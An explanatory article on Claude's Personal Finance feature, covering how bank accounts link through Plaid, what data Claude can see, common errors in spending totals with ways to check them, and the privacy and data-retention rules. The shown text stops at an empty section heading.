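# Personal Finance in Claude: Anthropic's tool for asking an AI about your bank accounts

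## What did Anthropic launch, and how did it come about?

On November 5, 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Personal Finance, a feature of its AI chatbot Claude that answers questions about a user's own money. Subscribers can link their bank and credit card accounts, and Claude uses the balances and transactions in them to answer. Plaid, a US company that connects apps to banks, transmits the data. Claude has read-only access, so it can see the accounts but cannot move money or change anything in them.

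Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026), describes an imagined user who is ten days from payday. The user asks where the month's money went, and Claude adds up the spending across the linked accounts and sorts it by category. When the user asks whether that is more than usual, Claude checks earlier months and points to a membership renewal. It then lists four payments that will leave the checking account before payday and calculates what will remain. The user can also ask Claude to build a spending chart, a calendar of bills or a dashboard, and can keep adjusting it. Anthropic's example illustrates the intended use and does not measure how often Claude gets such sums right.

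Anthropic promises no ads or sponsored recommendations in Personal Finance, and it has no credit cards, loans or savings accounts of its own to sell. It also says it did not design the feature to give investment advice.

### Who can use it

Personal Finance is available to subscribers in the United States on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans. It is not available on the Free plan or on Team and Enterprise, the plans that Anthropic sells to organizations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026). Eligible subscribers can use the feature on the web, in the desktop app and on iOS and Android phones, and can connect up to 16 banks.

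Anthropic is gradually releasing Personal Finance as a beta, meaning that it is still testing and changing the tool, so two people who pay for the same eligible plan may get it at different times. Users who have access will see a Personal Finance entry in Claude's sidebar. It opens the hub, a separate area whose chats have their own data rules. Anthropic suggests starting there with one linked account and a single question, such as whether the user can afford a trip in the spring.

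At launch, Anthropic set no date for finishing the US rollout or opening the feature to other countries, EconoTimes reported. *Claude Adds Personal Finance Tools, but Canada Misses Out for Now* (Qureshi, 2026), published the day after the announcement, said Canadians could not use the feature. Anthropic had also given no timetable for France or the rest of Europe, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Claude se dote d'un outil d'analyse des finances personnelles* (2026).

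### From "Money" to Personal Finance

The technology site Android Authority had spotted the feature in development in September, as Keverenge (2026) recalled on launch day in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*. The feature was then called "Money." On September 15, Rahmoune (2026) reported in *Claude lance une nouvelle fonctionnalité* that Anthropic was preparing it for Claude. It would analyze users' finances once they had connected a bank, and it might be available only in the United States at first.

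Seven weeks later, Anthropic released a product that fits that description, though the clearest change is its name. It analyzes users' accounts after they connect their bank, and it is available only in the United States.

By then OpenAI had offered account linking in ChatGPT for nearly six months, and Anthropic was preparing to list its shares on the Nasdaq (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Launches Claude Personal Finance Ahead of Nasdaq Listing*, 2026). Neither fact shows why Anthropic chose November. Plaid presented the launch as meeting a customer need. Its chief technology officer, Will Robinson, argued that most people already have enough financial information but lack help making sense of it. Plaid earns money from the connections, as Ehsan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s Claude Can Now Read Your Bank Accounts*, so Robinson's enthusiasm is to be expected.

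### What comes next

Anthropic is considering partnerships with regulated financial firms and licensed professionals, EconoTimes reported, but has not said when they might begin. Such partners could in principle handle the investment questions that Personal Finance doesn't cover. Anthropic has committed to very little, though, so a subscriber deciding whether to link an account has reason to judge the feature by what it does now.

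On November 23, eighteen days after the launch, *Anthropic adds personal finance feature to Claude* (Maxam, 2026) still described the feature as a beta for US subscribers on Pro, Max and Ultra. The article would not reflect any later expansion, so in December a subscriber's own sidebar is a better guide to availability.

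## How does Claude get a user's bank data, and what can it see?

Claude gets bank data through Plaid, a data aggregator that collects users' account data from banks and passes it to apps with their permission. Anthropic has confirmed that users sign in to their bank through Plaid, agree to Plaid's terms there and approve read-only access to the accounts they choose. Anthropic's announcement does not explain the connection in more detail, so further details come from Plaid's general documentation for app developers. Claude's connection very probably works the same way, because Plaid makes nearly all the apps it serves use the same connection window.

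### From the hub to the bank and back

A subscriber might have a checking account and a credit card at Chase and want Claude to see only the checking account. The subscriber opens the hub and chooses to connect an account. A Plaid window called Link appears, and the subscriber picks Chase from the list of banks. By then, according to Plaid's *Link overview*, the app has specified which kinds of data to request and which countries' banks to include.

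Link then sends the subscriber to Chase to sign in. On a computer, Chase's page normally opens in a new window. On a phone with the Chase app, the app can open instead and accept a fingerprint or face scan. Chase and Chime are the only US banks that offer this shortcut through Plaid, according to Plaid's *OAuth guide*.

After signing in, the subscriber approves the sharing and selects the accounts. They can share a checking account, for example, and leave out a credit card under the same login. Some banks also let them choose which kinds of information to share, but if they withhold something the app has marked as required, Link shows an error and they have to start again. They may therefore be unable to share an account's balance while hiding its transactions.

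Chase now returns the subscriber to Link. In the background, Link gives the app a temporary key, which the app exchanges with Plaid for an access token, a revocable key that lets the app fetch data without holding the user's bank password. The temporary key passes through the user's browser or phone, so it is short-lived. It expires after 30 minutes, according to AprovanLabs' *Exchange public token for an access token*, a copy of Plaid's technical reference. The access token has no expiry date, though Plaid's *Glossary* notes that a connection may need updating in some cases.

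According to Plaid's *Token endpoints*, each access token covers one login at one financial institution. If the subscriber had also shared the Chase card, the same token would have covered both accounts. An account at another bank needs a new sign-in and its own token.

A bank's permission can expire even though the access token does not. Plaid lists American Express, Capital One, Charles Schwab, Citibank, Fidelity, Navy Federal Credit Union, PNC and TD Bank among the institutions that make customers renew their consent every 12 months. Bank of America applies the same period to connections on its newer system, and USAA allows 18 months. Plaid alerts the app a week before the deadline. If the customer does not renew, new data stops arriving until they sign in again.

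### Bank sign-in pages and stored passwords

Chase's sign-in uses OAuth, a standard way for people to give a company access to their data without giving it their password. Customers type their password only on Chase's website or in its app. Chase then gives Plaid a token, which Plaid uses to fetch the data the customer agreed to share. Plaid gives a separate token to the app the customer is connecting, which uses it to request the data from Plaid.

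Data aggregators long relied on a cruder method, screen scraping. The aggregator keeps the customer's username and password, signs in to the bank's website as the customer, and copies the figures. The main danger, according to Stripe's *Screen scraping vs. APIs*, is that a breach of the aggregator's database could expose the password, which aggregators often store for as long as the customer uses the service. Stripe offers account linking itself and has an interest in promoting the newer method, but its point about stored passwords is sound.

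OAuth also gives customers finer control than sharing a password does. It normally works with an API, which a bank builds so that other companies' software can request data. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City points out that customers can then limit the amount and type of data they share, because the bank controls access. Anyone who has a customer's password can open every page that the customer can.

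Some banks use a method between these two. The customer types the password into Plaid's own window, and the bank gives Plaid an identifier to use on later visits. Plaid says it does not store the password in these cases. With other banks, Plaid still connects using the login details themselves, so whether Plaid has access to a customer's password depends on the bank.

OAuth is now the norm at the largest banks. Plaid's list of major US institutions that use it includes American Express, Bank of America, Capital One, Chase, Citi, Merrill, Navy Federal, PNC, U.S. Bank and Wells Fargo. Many of the biggest US banks require OAuth, so an app that does not support it cannot connect to them. Customers of smaller banks and credit unions are more likely to have to enter their bank password in Plaid's window.

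Anthropic says that Claude does not ask for or see the user's bank password, whichever method the bank uses. This assurance does not cover Plaid. Users can see where their password is going by checking whose page is open before they type it.

Bank of America recently warned customers against sharing their banking passwords with AI assistants, Keverenge reported. Customers who link a Bank of America account through OAuth can still follow that advice, because they enter their password with the bank.

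### Why Claude can read but not pay

Plaid sells access to bank data as separate products, and an app has to specify which ones it needs. According to Plaid's *Introduction to Balance*, Transactions suits personal finance tools, while Auth is for apps that move money or fund accounts. Auth supplies the account and routing numbers that an app needs to make payments through ACH, the network US banks use for direct deposits and transfers. Some banks, including Chase and PNC, supply substitutes for the customer's real numbers, but these also work for ACH payments.

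Transactions provides a record of past account activity. Each entry can include the date, amount, merchant, category and location, according to Plaid's *Introduction to Transactions*. An app can read two years of these entries, such as a $62 grocery purchase on Tuesday, but nothing in them lets it make a payment.

Anthropic's disclosures fit this arrangement. Anthropic says Claude sees only the last four digits of an account number, too few to set up a payment. The company does not name the Plaid products it requests, so its use of Transactions is an inference from the kinds of data Claude receives.

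At banks that use OAuth, Plaid returns an error if an app requests data that the customer's permission does not cover. To get that data, the app has to send the customer back through Link to approve it. So at these banks, Anthropic could not extend a user's original permission to payment details without the user's approval.

### What Claude sees and does not see

The list below combines Anthropic's description with details from its Help Center that EconoTimes reported. It applies only to accounts the user has chosen to link.

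| Information | Does Claude see it? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's name | Yes | |
| Account name, type and last four digits | Yes | Claude does not get the full account number |
| Balances | Yes | These may be a day or two old |
| Credit limits | Yes | |
| Transactions | Yes | Up to 24 months |
| Bank password | No | The user enters it with the bank or in Plaid's window |
| Investment holdings and trades | No | Claude sees the account's balance |
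| Interest rates | No | Interest charges can appear as transactions |
| Loan terms | No | Claude sees the loan's balance |

Claude probably lacks detailed investment data because of which Plaid products Anthropic chose. Plaid's Transactions product covers checking and savings accounts, credit cards, and loans such as mortgages and student loans. In October 2026 Plaid extended it to other loans, including auto loans and lines of credit. Transaction history from investment accounts comes through a separate product, Investments. Claude can therefore report how much is in a retirement account but not which funds it holds. Ehsan observed that this gap matters most to people near retirement.

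Claude can see interest charges on a user's borrowing, but not the interest rate. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks what an APR is (the yearly cost of borrowing, as a percentage) and how much theirs has cost this year. Claude explains the term and adds up the interest charges. A user who wants to compare two loans has to supply the rates.

The 24 months of history suggest that Anthropic asks for the most Plaid will request from a bank, which is 730 days. The default is 90 days. An app that wants more has to ask when it first connects, because it cannot lengthen the history later without deleting the connection and making a new one, according to Plaid's *Why does this Item include only three months of transaction history*.

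The history may also take time to arrive. Plaid often has no transactions ready when an app first requests them. If the app loads the data in two stages, Plaid can supply the most recent 30 days before the rest. A user who asks for a comparison with last year right after linking an account might do so before the older transactions are available.

The transaction records are mostly complete. Plaid says that every transaction has an amount, date and description, and that about 95% have a category. When a purchase involves a merchant, the record includes the merchant's name about 97% of the time. The missing categories and names cause some of Claude's errors when it sorts spending.

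The 16-bank limit counts banks, not accounts, so a checking account, a savings account and a card at one bank should count once. All the banks must be in the United States, according to Era's *How to use Claude Personal Finance with any bank*, which cites Anthropic's Help Center. Era sells a rival service that links foreign banks, so it benefits from pointing this out. Plaid also connects to banks in Britain and the European Union, so the restriction comes from Anthropic's product, not from the reach of Plaid's network.

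Individual banks set limits too. Plaid warns developers that Capital One does not let customers link a credit card with past-due payments, so someone who has fallen behind on a Capital One card may be unable to show Claude the debt they most need help with.

### Why a balance can be out of date

EconoTimes reported that Anthropic warns balances may be a day or two behind the bank's records. This is probably because Claude usually reads a stored copy of the balance instead of requesting the current one from the bank.

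Plaid typically checks for new transactions one to four times a day, depending on the bank. It saves the balance at each check, and an app that requests transactions receives that saved balance with them. Plaid says the balance doesn't change until the next check retrieves new data, however often the app requests it. This schedule alone would explain a delay of hours. The bank may also take time to update its own records, which can add to the delay, but Anthropic doesn't break down its estimated delay of a day or two.

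Plaid can also fetch a live balance, but it charges the app for each successful request. Plaid says half of these requests take about three seconds or more, and one in 20 takes about 11 seconds or more. The fee and the delay give any app a reason to rely on stored balances for everyday questions. Anthropic has not said whether Claude ever requests a live balance.

Even an up-to-date balance can differ from the number a user expects, because banks keep both a current balance, which leaves out pending transactions, and an available balance, which accounts for them. If someone with $500 in a checking account spends $80 by debit card, the current balance stays at $500 until the payment settles, while the available balance is $420. That difference could determine whether a bill clears before payday. Plaid usually receives both balances, but the available balance is missing in about 9% of cases.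 Capital One does not pass on pending transactions.

A broken connection can cause a much longer delay. The bank may require the customer to accept new terms or enter another security code, and until they do, Plaid may be unable to collect new data. Plaid records the time of its last successful update and lets apps show it to users. A Claude user can also check for a delay by asking Claude for the latest transaction in an account and comparing it with the latest one in the bank's app.

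### How to unlink an account

A user can unlink an account in Claude at any time, and Anthropic says Claude can then no longer see that account's data. Anthropic does not explain in its announcement what happens to the connection at Plaid. Apps that use Plaid can tell it to remove a connection, which revokes the access token. Claude may well do this when a user unlinks the last account at a bank, but the user can check with Plaid to be sure.

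Users can disconnect an app from their bank in the Plaid Portal, at my.plaid.com, where they manage connections made through Plaid. After creating a Portal account, the user opens the Overview tab, selects the app and goes to "Manage connections." There they choose to disconnect the app, pick the bank and confirm. The app can then no longer get data from that bank through Plaid, according to Plaid's *How do I disconnect my financial accounts from an app*.

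Unlike the setting in Claude, the Portal shows connections to other apps and the types of data each one receives, although Plaid says there are some exceptions. It also lets people delete the financial data Plaid holds, which is a separate step from disconnecting an app. Disconnecting only stops future sharing, so the app may keep what it has already collected. Anyone who wants that data deleted has to ask the app's maker.

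Many banks that use OAuth also let customers withdraw permission on the bank's own website. If a customer withdraws it for the whole login, Plaid takes roughly 24 to 48 hours to mark the connection as needing a new sign-in. If they withdraw it for only one account, that account drops out of the data and Plaid doesn't alert the app. Claude's spending totals could then shrink without an obvious reason.

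Chase customers who want to show Claude fewer accounts have to change their selection in the Security Center on Chase's website. An app cannot remove individual accounts from an existing Chase connection, and deleting the connection and linking Chase again keeps the earlier selection.

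## What can Claude work out from the data, and where can the numbers go wrong?

Answering most questions about everyday money means choosing some transactions and adding them up. Choosing is harder than adding, because a bank's record shows that $600 left an account but may not show whether the customer spent it.

### Spending totals and comparisons

When a user asks where the month's money went, Claude has to gather the month's transactions from every linked account, leave out any that aren't spending, sort the rest into categories, and add them up. In Anthropic's example, the total is $4,309.37. More than half of that went to rent and utilities and $1,024.51 to food and drink, leaving less than about $1,130 for everything else.

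To answer "Is that more than usual?", Claude needs a second total and a fair way to compare the two. Suppose the user asks on the 21st and normally spends $1,400 a month on food and drink. The $1,024.51 spent so far is 27% below that, but at the same daily rate it would reach about $1,464 by the end of a 30-day month, slightly more than usual. Claude could instead compare the first 21 days of each month, but that might give a different answer for someone who does most of their shopping in the first week. If Claude just answers "a bit less than usual," the user can't tell which method it used.

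The choice of earlier months also affects the comparison. December is a poor match for September because of heating bills and holiday gifts, but with two years of history, Claude can compare one December with the previous one.

Claude could correctly answer "Am I spending more than I make?" with yes for last month and no for last year, because some months have more paychecks than others. Someone who takes home $2,000 every two weeks receives $4,000 in most months and $6,000 in two months of the year. If they spend $4,200 a month, they fall $200 short in ten months but still finish the year $1,600 ahead.

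### What is left before payday

In Anthropic's example, subtracting the four payments due in the ten days before payday from the checking balance leaves $1,393.22.

Claude presumably predicts upcoming bills from earlier ones, because the data Anthropic describes consist of balances and past transactions, with no list of future bills. Rent that has left the account on the first of every month for a year is easy to predict. A credit card bill is harder, because the amount changes every month. Claude can see what the user owes on a linked card, but that figure may include purchases that are not due until the following bill. Claude also has to predict payday from earlier deposits, unless the user supplies the date.

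The $1,393.22 is what remains after bills, but before food and other everyday spending. As an illustration, suppose the $1,024.51 of food and drink covers 21 days, or about $48.79 a day. At that rate, the user would spend about $488 more in the ten days before payday and have about $905 left. If the remaining $1,130 or so of everyday spending also continued at the same rate, it would take up to another $538 and leave about $367. That figure is pessimistic because it assumes the user repeats one-off purchases.

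The answer also depends on how the user pays. If they buy food with a credit card, the money stays in checking until they pay the card bill, so they could reach payday with the full $1,393.22 but owe more on the card. A user who wants to know what they can safely spend should ask what will be left after bills and normal food spending, including card purchases.

An old balance adds to the uncertainty. With food spending at $48.79 a day, a two-day-old balance could miss about $98 of it.

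### Double charges, rising bills and interest

Anthropic says a user can ask whether anything looks off, and Claude can point out duplicate charges, unexpected fees and bills that have gradually increased. To find duplicate charges, Claude has to look for entries with the same merchant and amount a short time apart. Two $64.20 charges from one restaurant on the same evening are worth asking about, but two $2.90 subway fares on the same day are probably a round trip. Claude can flag both pairs, but the user has to decide whether either is a mistake.

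Claude can find rising bills by comparing payments to the same company over time. An internet bill that went from $60 in January to $75 in November has risen by 25%, or $180 a year. Electricity bills are harder to compare because a household with air conditioning will use more in July than in April. Comparing this July with last July removes most of the seasonal effect, although a hotter summer could still explain the difference.

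Claude can see interest charges but not the interest rate. If a card has charged $45 of interest in each of the past 11 months, Claude can add up the charges and report $495.

Claude could estimate the card's interest rate from the monthly interest charge. If the average balance was $2,400, a $45 charge is 1.875% of it, or about 22.5% a year. But Claude sees today's balance, so it would have to estimate the average by working backward through purchases and payments. The same $45 implies a rate of 27% if the true average was $2,000, and about 19.3% if it was $2,800. A card may also charge different rates on purchases and cash advances, in which case the estimate blends them. The card statement gives the actual rates, so it is the better source for anyone comparing debts.

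Mortgage interest can be harder to find. A mortgage payment usually leaves a checking account as a single sum that covers interest, loan repayment, and often property tax and insurance. Claude cannot tell from that entry alone how much was interest.

### Charts, calendars and dashboards

Anthropic's announcement lists charts, calendars and dashboards, and Era says Claude can also display budgets. A weekly chart uses the same totals as a monthly breakdown, grouped by different dates. A calendar needs the same predictions as the payday question, and a budget compares spending so far with a limit.

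A chart can make an error easier to spot. If the spending total wrongly includes a card payment, one week may look much higher than the others. A calendar helps less, because if Claude fails to predict a bill, the day it is due just looks empty.

### Where the totals go wrong

ChatGPT's rival feature also gets bank data through Plaid, so it works from similar records. OpenAI's help page *Finances in ChatGPT* warns that a spending breakdown may look wrong if it includes transfers, credit card payments, reimbursements or duplicate pending transactions. Missing accounts and incomplete updates can also distort the dashboard. The same problems can arise in Claude, though nobody has published figures on how often they do.

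The sums in this table are illustrations.

| What happened | Correct spending | Spending with the error |
|---|---|---|
| The user buys something for $600 on a card, then pays the $600 card bill | $600 | $1,200 |
| The user moves $500 from checking to their own savings account | $0 | $500 |
| A $50 pending restaurant charge settles at $60 after the tip, and both entries count | $60 | $110 |
| The user returns $120 shoes for a full refund, and the refund does not count | $0 | $120 |
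| The user pays $100 for a group dinner and friends repay $75 | $25 | $100 |
| The user spends $250 on groceries with an unlinked card | $250 | $0 |

To avoid counting a $600 purchase twice, Claude should count the purchase and ignore the card payment if the user has linked the card. If they have linked just the checking account, the payment is the only record of the purchase, so Claude should count it. Even then, the user sees a single $600 payment to a card company and cannot tell how much of it went on groceries or clothes.

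Transfers and refunds can distort income as well as spending. If Claude counts the $500 transfer as spending from checking and as income in savings, both totals are $500 too high. The difference between them is still right, so Claude can correctly answer "Am I spending more than I make?" even when both totals are wrong.

Refunds can also skew monthly totals when they arrive in a later month than the purchase. If the user buys the shoes on November 28 and gets the money back on December 5, November's spending looks $120 too high and December's looks $120 too low. Neither month contains a counting error, and the two-month total is right.

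A wrong category does not change the total, but it can make comparisons misleading. Suppose someone spends $90 on groceries and $60 on clothing at a superstore. The bank normally records a single $150 purchase, and putting it all under groceries overstates that category by $60. Even a more capable model would need the receipt to fix this. Cash causes a similar problem, since the record of a $200 withdrawal doesn't show what the person later bought with it.

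Forecasts can miss a bill that has never appeared in the user's records. A user who bought a car last winter may have a $900 insurance renewal due for the first time. Claude has no earlier renewal to find, so it could easily leave the bill out. In the payday illustration, that bill would use up almost all of the $905. Even an annual bill the user has paid before appears only about twice in two years of records, and only once if the bank supplied a shorter history.

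### What the evidence says about accuracy

No independent test of Personal Finance appears to have come out by early December 2026, a month after launch. The launch reports by Keverenge and Ehsan describe what the feature can do but don't measure how well it works, and Anthropic's announcement gives no accuracy score. The closest evidence comes from ChatGPT and from research on the separate skills the task requires.

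OpenAI tested its models on difficult personal finance tasks with help from more than 50 finance professionals. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) reports scores of 79 out of 100 for GPT-5.5 Thinking and 82.5 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Each score is a weighted mix of accuracy and experts' grades for response quality, so a well-explained answer with a wrong total could still earn points, and a score of 79 does not mean that 79% of the sums were right. OpenAI was also testing its own product, and it has released newer models since May. The scores suggest that these models were useful but fallible on hard questions. They don't measure how often ChatGPT or Claude gets a simple monthly total wrong.

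#### Adding up and choosing what to add

Language models can make mistakes when they write out a total directly, but they can also write a short program to calculate it, and the evidence for that approach is reassuring. In *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026), the open model Qwen got all 1,200 tasks right when it wrote and ran code to combine records, beating the paper's own method, which avoids writing a program, by 8.9 percentage points. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025), an earlier comparison of 15 models, found that writing code often beat answering directly when models had to filter data and add it up. Anthropic did not say in its announcement which method Claude uses in Personal Finance.

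A program can add correctly but include the wrong transactions. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that query databases, says that models rarely invent a number and more often pick the wrong column or definition, then do correct arithmetic on it. The paper offers this as background and did not measure it, but it closely matches the card payment problem, where adding $600 and $600 to get $1,200 is also correct arithmetic.

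Rocket Money, a personal finance app, reports a similar experience with Rowan, its text-message assistant, which runs on Claude. In Anthropic's *Rocket Money on building agents that fix their own code*, the company's head of AI engineering, Chase Adams, says that trial users have not run into any meaningful pattern of made-up answers, and that when they think they have found one, the cause turns out to be a problem in the underlying data. Adams gives no figures, and the interview is promotional material for Claude. Rowan also passes each request through several specialized steps, so its results may not apply to Personal Finance. Still, if a total looks strange, it makes sense to check the records before the arithmetic.

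#### Open-ended and follow-up questions

"Does anything look off?" is a harder request than "What did I spend on food?" because the user hasn't specified what to look for. *SleuthBench* (2026) tested a comparable skill by hiding patterns in tables of 1,000 rows and asking six advanced models, including three Claude models (Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5), to find them. All six could write and run code, but the paper still describes the benchmark as challenging. Its tables are not bank records, and a double charge is simpler than many statistical patterns. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat "nothing looks unusual" as proof that every charge is correct.

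Follow-up questions add another risk. *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) examined 57 conversations, each with several exchanges, in which healthcare professionals used GPT-5.4 to query medical data. It found 52 wrong answers. About a third of the errors came from matching keywords or names, and an early mistake could carry through into later answers. Similarly, if Claude first counts a card payment as spending, it may then call the month unusually expensive and underestimate how much the user can save.

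#### Sorting transactions into categories

Specialized systems still make many mistakes when they categorize business transactions. *Categorising SME Bank Transactions with Machine Learning and Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) reports 73.49% accuracy on small companies' bank transactions. On data from the accounting program QuickBooks, the system in *Transaction Categorization with Relational Deep Learning in QuickBooks* (2025) ranked the right category first 68.67% of the time and in its top five 88.04% of the time. This suggests that many of its errors came from confusing plausible categories.

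Household spending should be easier to sort, because a household may be content with a broad category like "food and drink," while businesses often need finer distinctions. Plaid also gives Claude a category for most transactions. These figures are therefore a poor guide to Claude's error rate, but they show why users should expect to correct some categories by hand.

#### General questions about money

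Other studies test financial knowledge without giving the model anyone's bank records. *Can AI Help with Your Personal Finances?* (Hean, Saha and Saha, 2024) tested several chatbots, including an early version of Claude, on questions about mortgages, taxes, loans and investments, and reported an average accuracy of about 70%. Newer models do much better on at least some topics. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often had near-perfect scores on core subjects such as whether to buy or rent a home. Scores on income tax planning varied more, from 40% to 100% among the commercial models, and the freely downloadable models scored 30% or less.

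Chatbots have scored lower in consumer tests, though these measure more than accuracy. In 2025 the British consumer organization Which? put 40 questions to six AI tools and had experts grade the answers for accuracy, clarity, usefulness and other qualities. The scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity, TechRound reported. Claude was not in the test, and the questions also covered law, health and travel. Journalists at Money who graded ChatGPT and Gemini on personal finance sometimes differed by two full letter grades, which is a reason to be cautious about any single score for the quality of financial answers, including OpenAI's.

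These tests are much better evidence of whether Claude can explain an APR or a tax rule than of whether it can tell a transfer from a purchase, which most questions in Personal Finance depend on.

### How to check an answer

Anthropic advises users to ask which transactions are behind a number and to check important figures with their bank. It helps to ask for a list with dates, accounts and amounts, sorted from largest to smallest, because a few large entries can cause most of an error. In the $4,309.37 example, one $600 card payment counted by mistake would make up about 14% of the total. Entries worth checking are card payments, transfers to the user's own accounts and amounts that appear twice.

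The list won't show transactions that never reached Claude. To find those, the user can ask which accounts and dates the answer covers, then check one account against the bank's statement. The opening balance plus money in, minus money out, should equal the closing balance. If a checking account began the month with $2,000, received $4,000 and paid out $4,300, it should end with $1,700. If the statement shows $1,450 instead, $250 of payments may be missing from Claude's records. This test has to include transfers and card payments, because that money also left the account.

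A more specific question also leaves Claude less to guess. Instead of "What did I spend?", the user can ask "What did I spend in November, leaving out card payments and transfers between my accounts, and subtracting refunds?" This wording works only if the user has linked the cards they use. To compare months, the user can ask for the same number of days in each.

For a payday forecast, the user should take the current balance from the bank's app and ask Claude to list every bill it included, with the expected date and amount. They can then add anything Claude couldn't have known about, such as a first insurance renewal or an uncashed check.

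If the user finds an error partway through a conversation, they should ask Claude to recalculate the later answers too. According to Era, Anthropic designed Claude not to save anything to memory from a chat in which it has used linked accounts, so the user may have to repeat a correction in the next chat, such as explaining that a monthly $500 payment goes to their own savings.

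## How private and how secure is a linked account?

Personal Finance can't move a user's money, so the main risk is to their information, including up to two years of transactions. Anthropic promises more privacy for chats in the hub than elsewhere in Claude, but Plaid follows its own rules.

### Training and memory

Anthropic says it does not use conversations in the hub for model training. Everywhere else in Claude, the user's privacy settings apply. Until 2025, Anthropic trained on ordinary chats only if the user had turned that setting on. It now may use them unless the user turns it off (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Anthropic describes this as users choosing to allow training, but subscribers who don't remember choosing may want to check the setting before discussing money outside the hub.

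Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists two exceptions that apply even when the setting is off. If Anthropic's systems flag a chat for safety review, the company may use it to train the models that enforce its rules. It may also train on material that users send through the thumbs up and thumbs down buttons. Anthropic wrote these data rules before it launched Personal Finance, and its launch announcement doesn't mention exceptions for the hub. Users can avoid the second exception by not using the feedback buttons in the hub.

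By default, Claude saves facts about a user as they chat and draws on them in later conversations. Chats in which Claude has used linked accounts are an exception. Claude is supposed to keep their contents out of its memory and leave them out of later searches, according to Anthropic's Help Center article *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, which confirms what Era reported.

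The training rule depends on where the chat takes place, while the memory rule depends on whether Claude has used a linked account. If a user opens the hub and writes, "I lost my job last week. What can I cut?", Claude could save the job loss to memory before it looks at any account. Anthropic's wording doesn't rule that out. The user can read and delete what Claude remembers in Settings, under "Your Claude."

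Anthropic never lets Claude save financial account numbers to memory, even if the user asks. By default, it also keeps sensitive topics such as health, religion and politics out of memory. Anthropic's examples of sensitive topics don't include money, so Claude may well remember a debt that a user mentions in an ordinary chat.

### A bank statement in an ordinary chat

Suppose a user pastes a statement from an unlinked account at a small credit union into an ordinary chat to ask about a fee. The statement includes their name, address, full account number and a month of transactions. Because the chat is outside the hub, Anthropic may use it for model training if the user's settings allow that. Claude may also remember that the user pays $300 a month in child support, and it can find the chat in a later search.

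If the user had linked the account and asked the same question in the hub, Claude would have seen only the last four digits of the account number, and Anthropic would not have trained on the chat. Linking can therefore be more private than pasting with respect to Anthropic, but it also gives Plaid the data.

Leaving aside flagged chats and feedback, Anthropic's rules work out as follows.

| Type of chat | Model training | Memory |
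|---|---|---|
| In the hub, using a linked account | No | Designed not to save anything once Claude has used the account |
| Ordinary chat, training setting on | Yes, Anthropic may use it | Yes, unless the user turns memory off |
| Ordinary chat, training setting off | No | Yes, unless the user turns memory off |
| Incognito chat | No | No |

An incognito chat, which doesn't appear in the user's chat history, is the best place to share a statement from an unlinked account. Removing the account number first also makes sense. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* recommends care with bank account details and credit card numbers in any chat.

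### How long Anthropic keeps the data

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets these periods for Claude's consumer plans.

| Data | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| A chat the user deletes | It leaves the chat history at once and Anthropic's storage within 30 days |
| A chat the user allows for model training | Up to 5 years, in a form that does not identify the user |
| A chat flagged as breaking the usage rules | Up to 2 years, and up to 7 years for the safety scores |
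| Feedback, such as a thumbs down | 5 years |

Anthropic can keep chats longer if the law requires it or to resolve a dispute. These periods apply to chats, and the general rules don't mention the balances and transactions that Claude fetches from a bank. For details on how it uses and keeps that data, Anthropic refers users to a separate Help Center article, *Use Personal Finance in Claude*, which is worth reading before linking an account.

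Unlinking an account stops Claude from seeing its data, but Anthropic doesn't say that unlinking removes figures from earlier chats. If Claude told the user in November that they had spent $1,024.51 on food and drink, that answer presumably stays in the chat until the user deletes the chat. The deleted chat should be gone from Anthropic's storage within 30 days. Deleting a chat doesn't delete any memories Claude saved from it, so the user has to remove those separately.

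Anthropic's *Delete your Claude account* advises subscribers to unlink their banks before their paid plan ends, even if they have already canceled it, because they can't open Personal Finance afterward. This suggests that the bank stays linked when a subscription lapses. Anyone whose plan has already ended can follow the steps in the Help Center article or disconnect the bank in the Plaid Portal.

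#### Who at Anthropic can see the chats

When users allow training on their ordinary chats, Anthropic limits access to those chats to a small number of staff who work on training. It removes the link to the user's email address or other ID before anyone reviews the chats, and it uses software to filter or obscure sensitive data. Anthropic's announcement doesn't say which employees can see chats in the hub. Anthropic doesn't train on hub chats, so safety review is the most likely reason for a person to read one.

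Anthropic also says that it doesn't sell users' data. It repeated that promise in July in *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, when it added details about what it exchanges with outside services that users connect to Claude.

### What Plaid keeps

Anthropic's promise not to train on hub chats does not bind Plaid. Plaid's privacy policy has a clause on using financial data to develop AI, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas found no specific way to opt out of that use. People can only withdraw their consent or ask Plaid to delete their data, but anyone who wants to keep using Personal Finance needs Plaid to keep handling their data.

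Plaid may also keep data after a person disconnects every app. ConductAtlas warns that the legal, tax and accounting reasons Plaid's terms give for keeping data are broad enough to let it hold a banking history indefinitely. This is an outside reading of the terms and doesn't show that Plaid keeps everyone's data forever.

ConductAtlas advises users who want their data deleted to disconnect all apps in the Plaid Portal first, then send a deletion request there or to privacy@plaid.com. Californians have a legal right to a response within 45 days and may also be able to tell Plaid not to sell or share their data.

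In 2022 a federal court in California approved a $58 million settlement of a class action over Plaid's handling of bank data. The plaintiffs accused Plaid of collecting more data than apps needed and of using login screens that looked like the banks' own. Plaid denied wrongdoing but agreed to delete some data, store less and tell people more clearly how to manage their connections. Many large banks have since moved to OAuth, so the complaint about imitation screens applies to fewer connections.

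### What two years of transactions reveal

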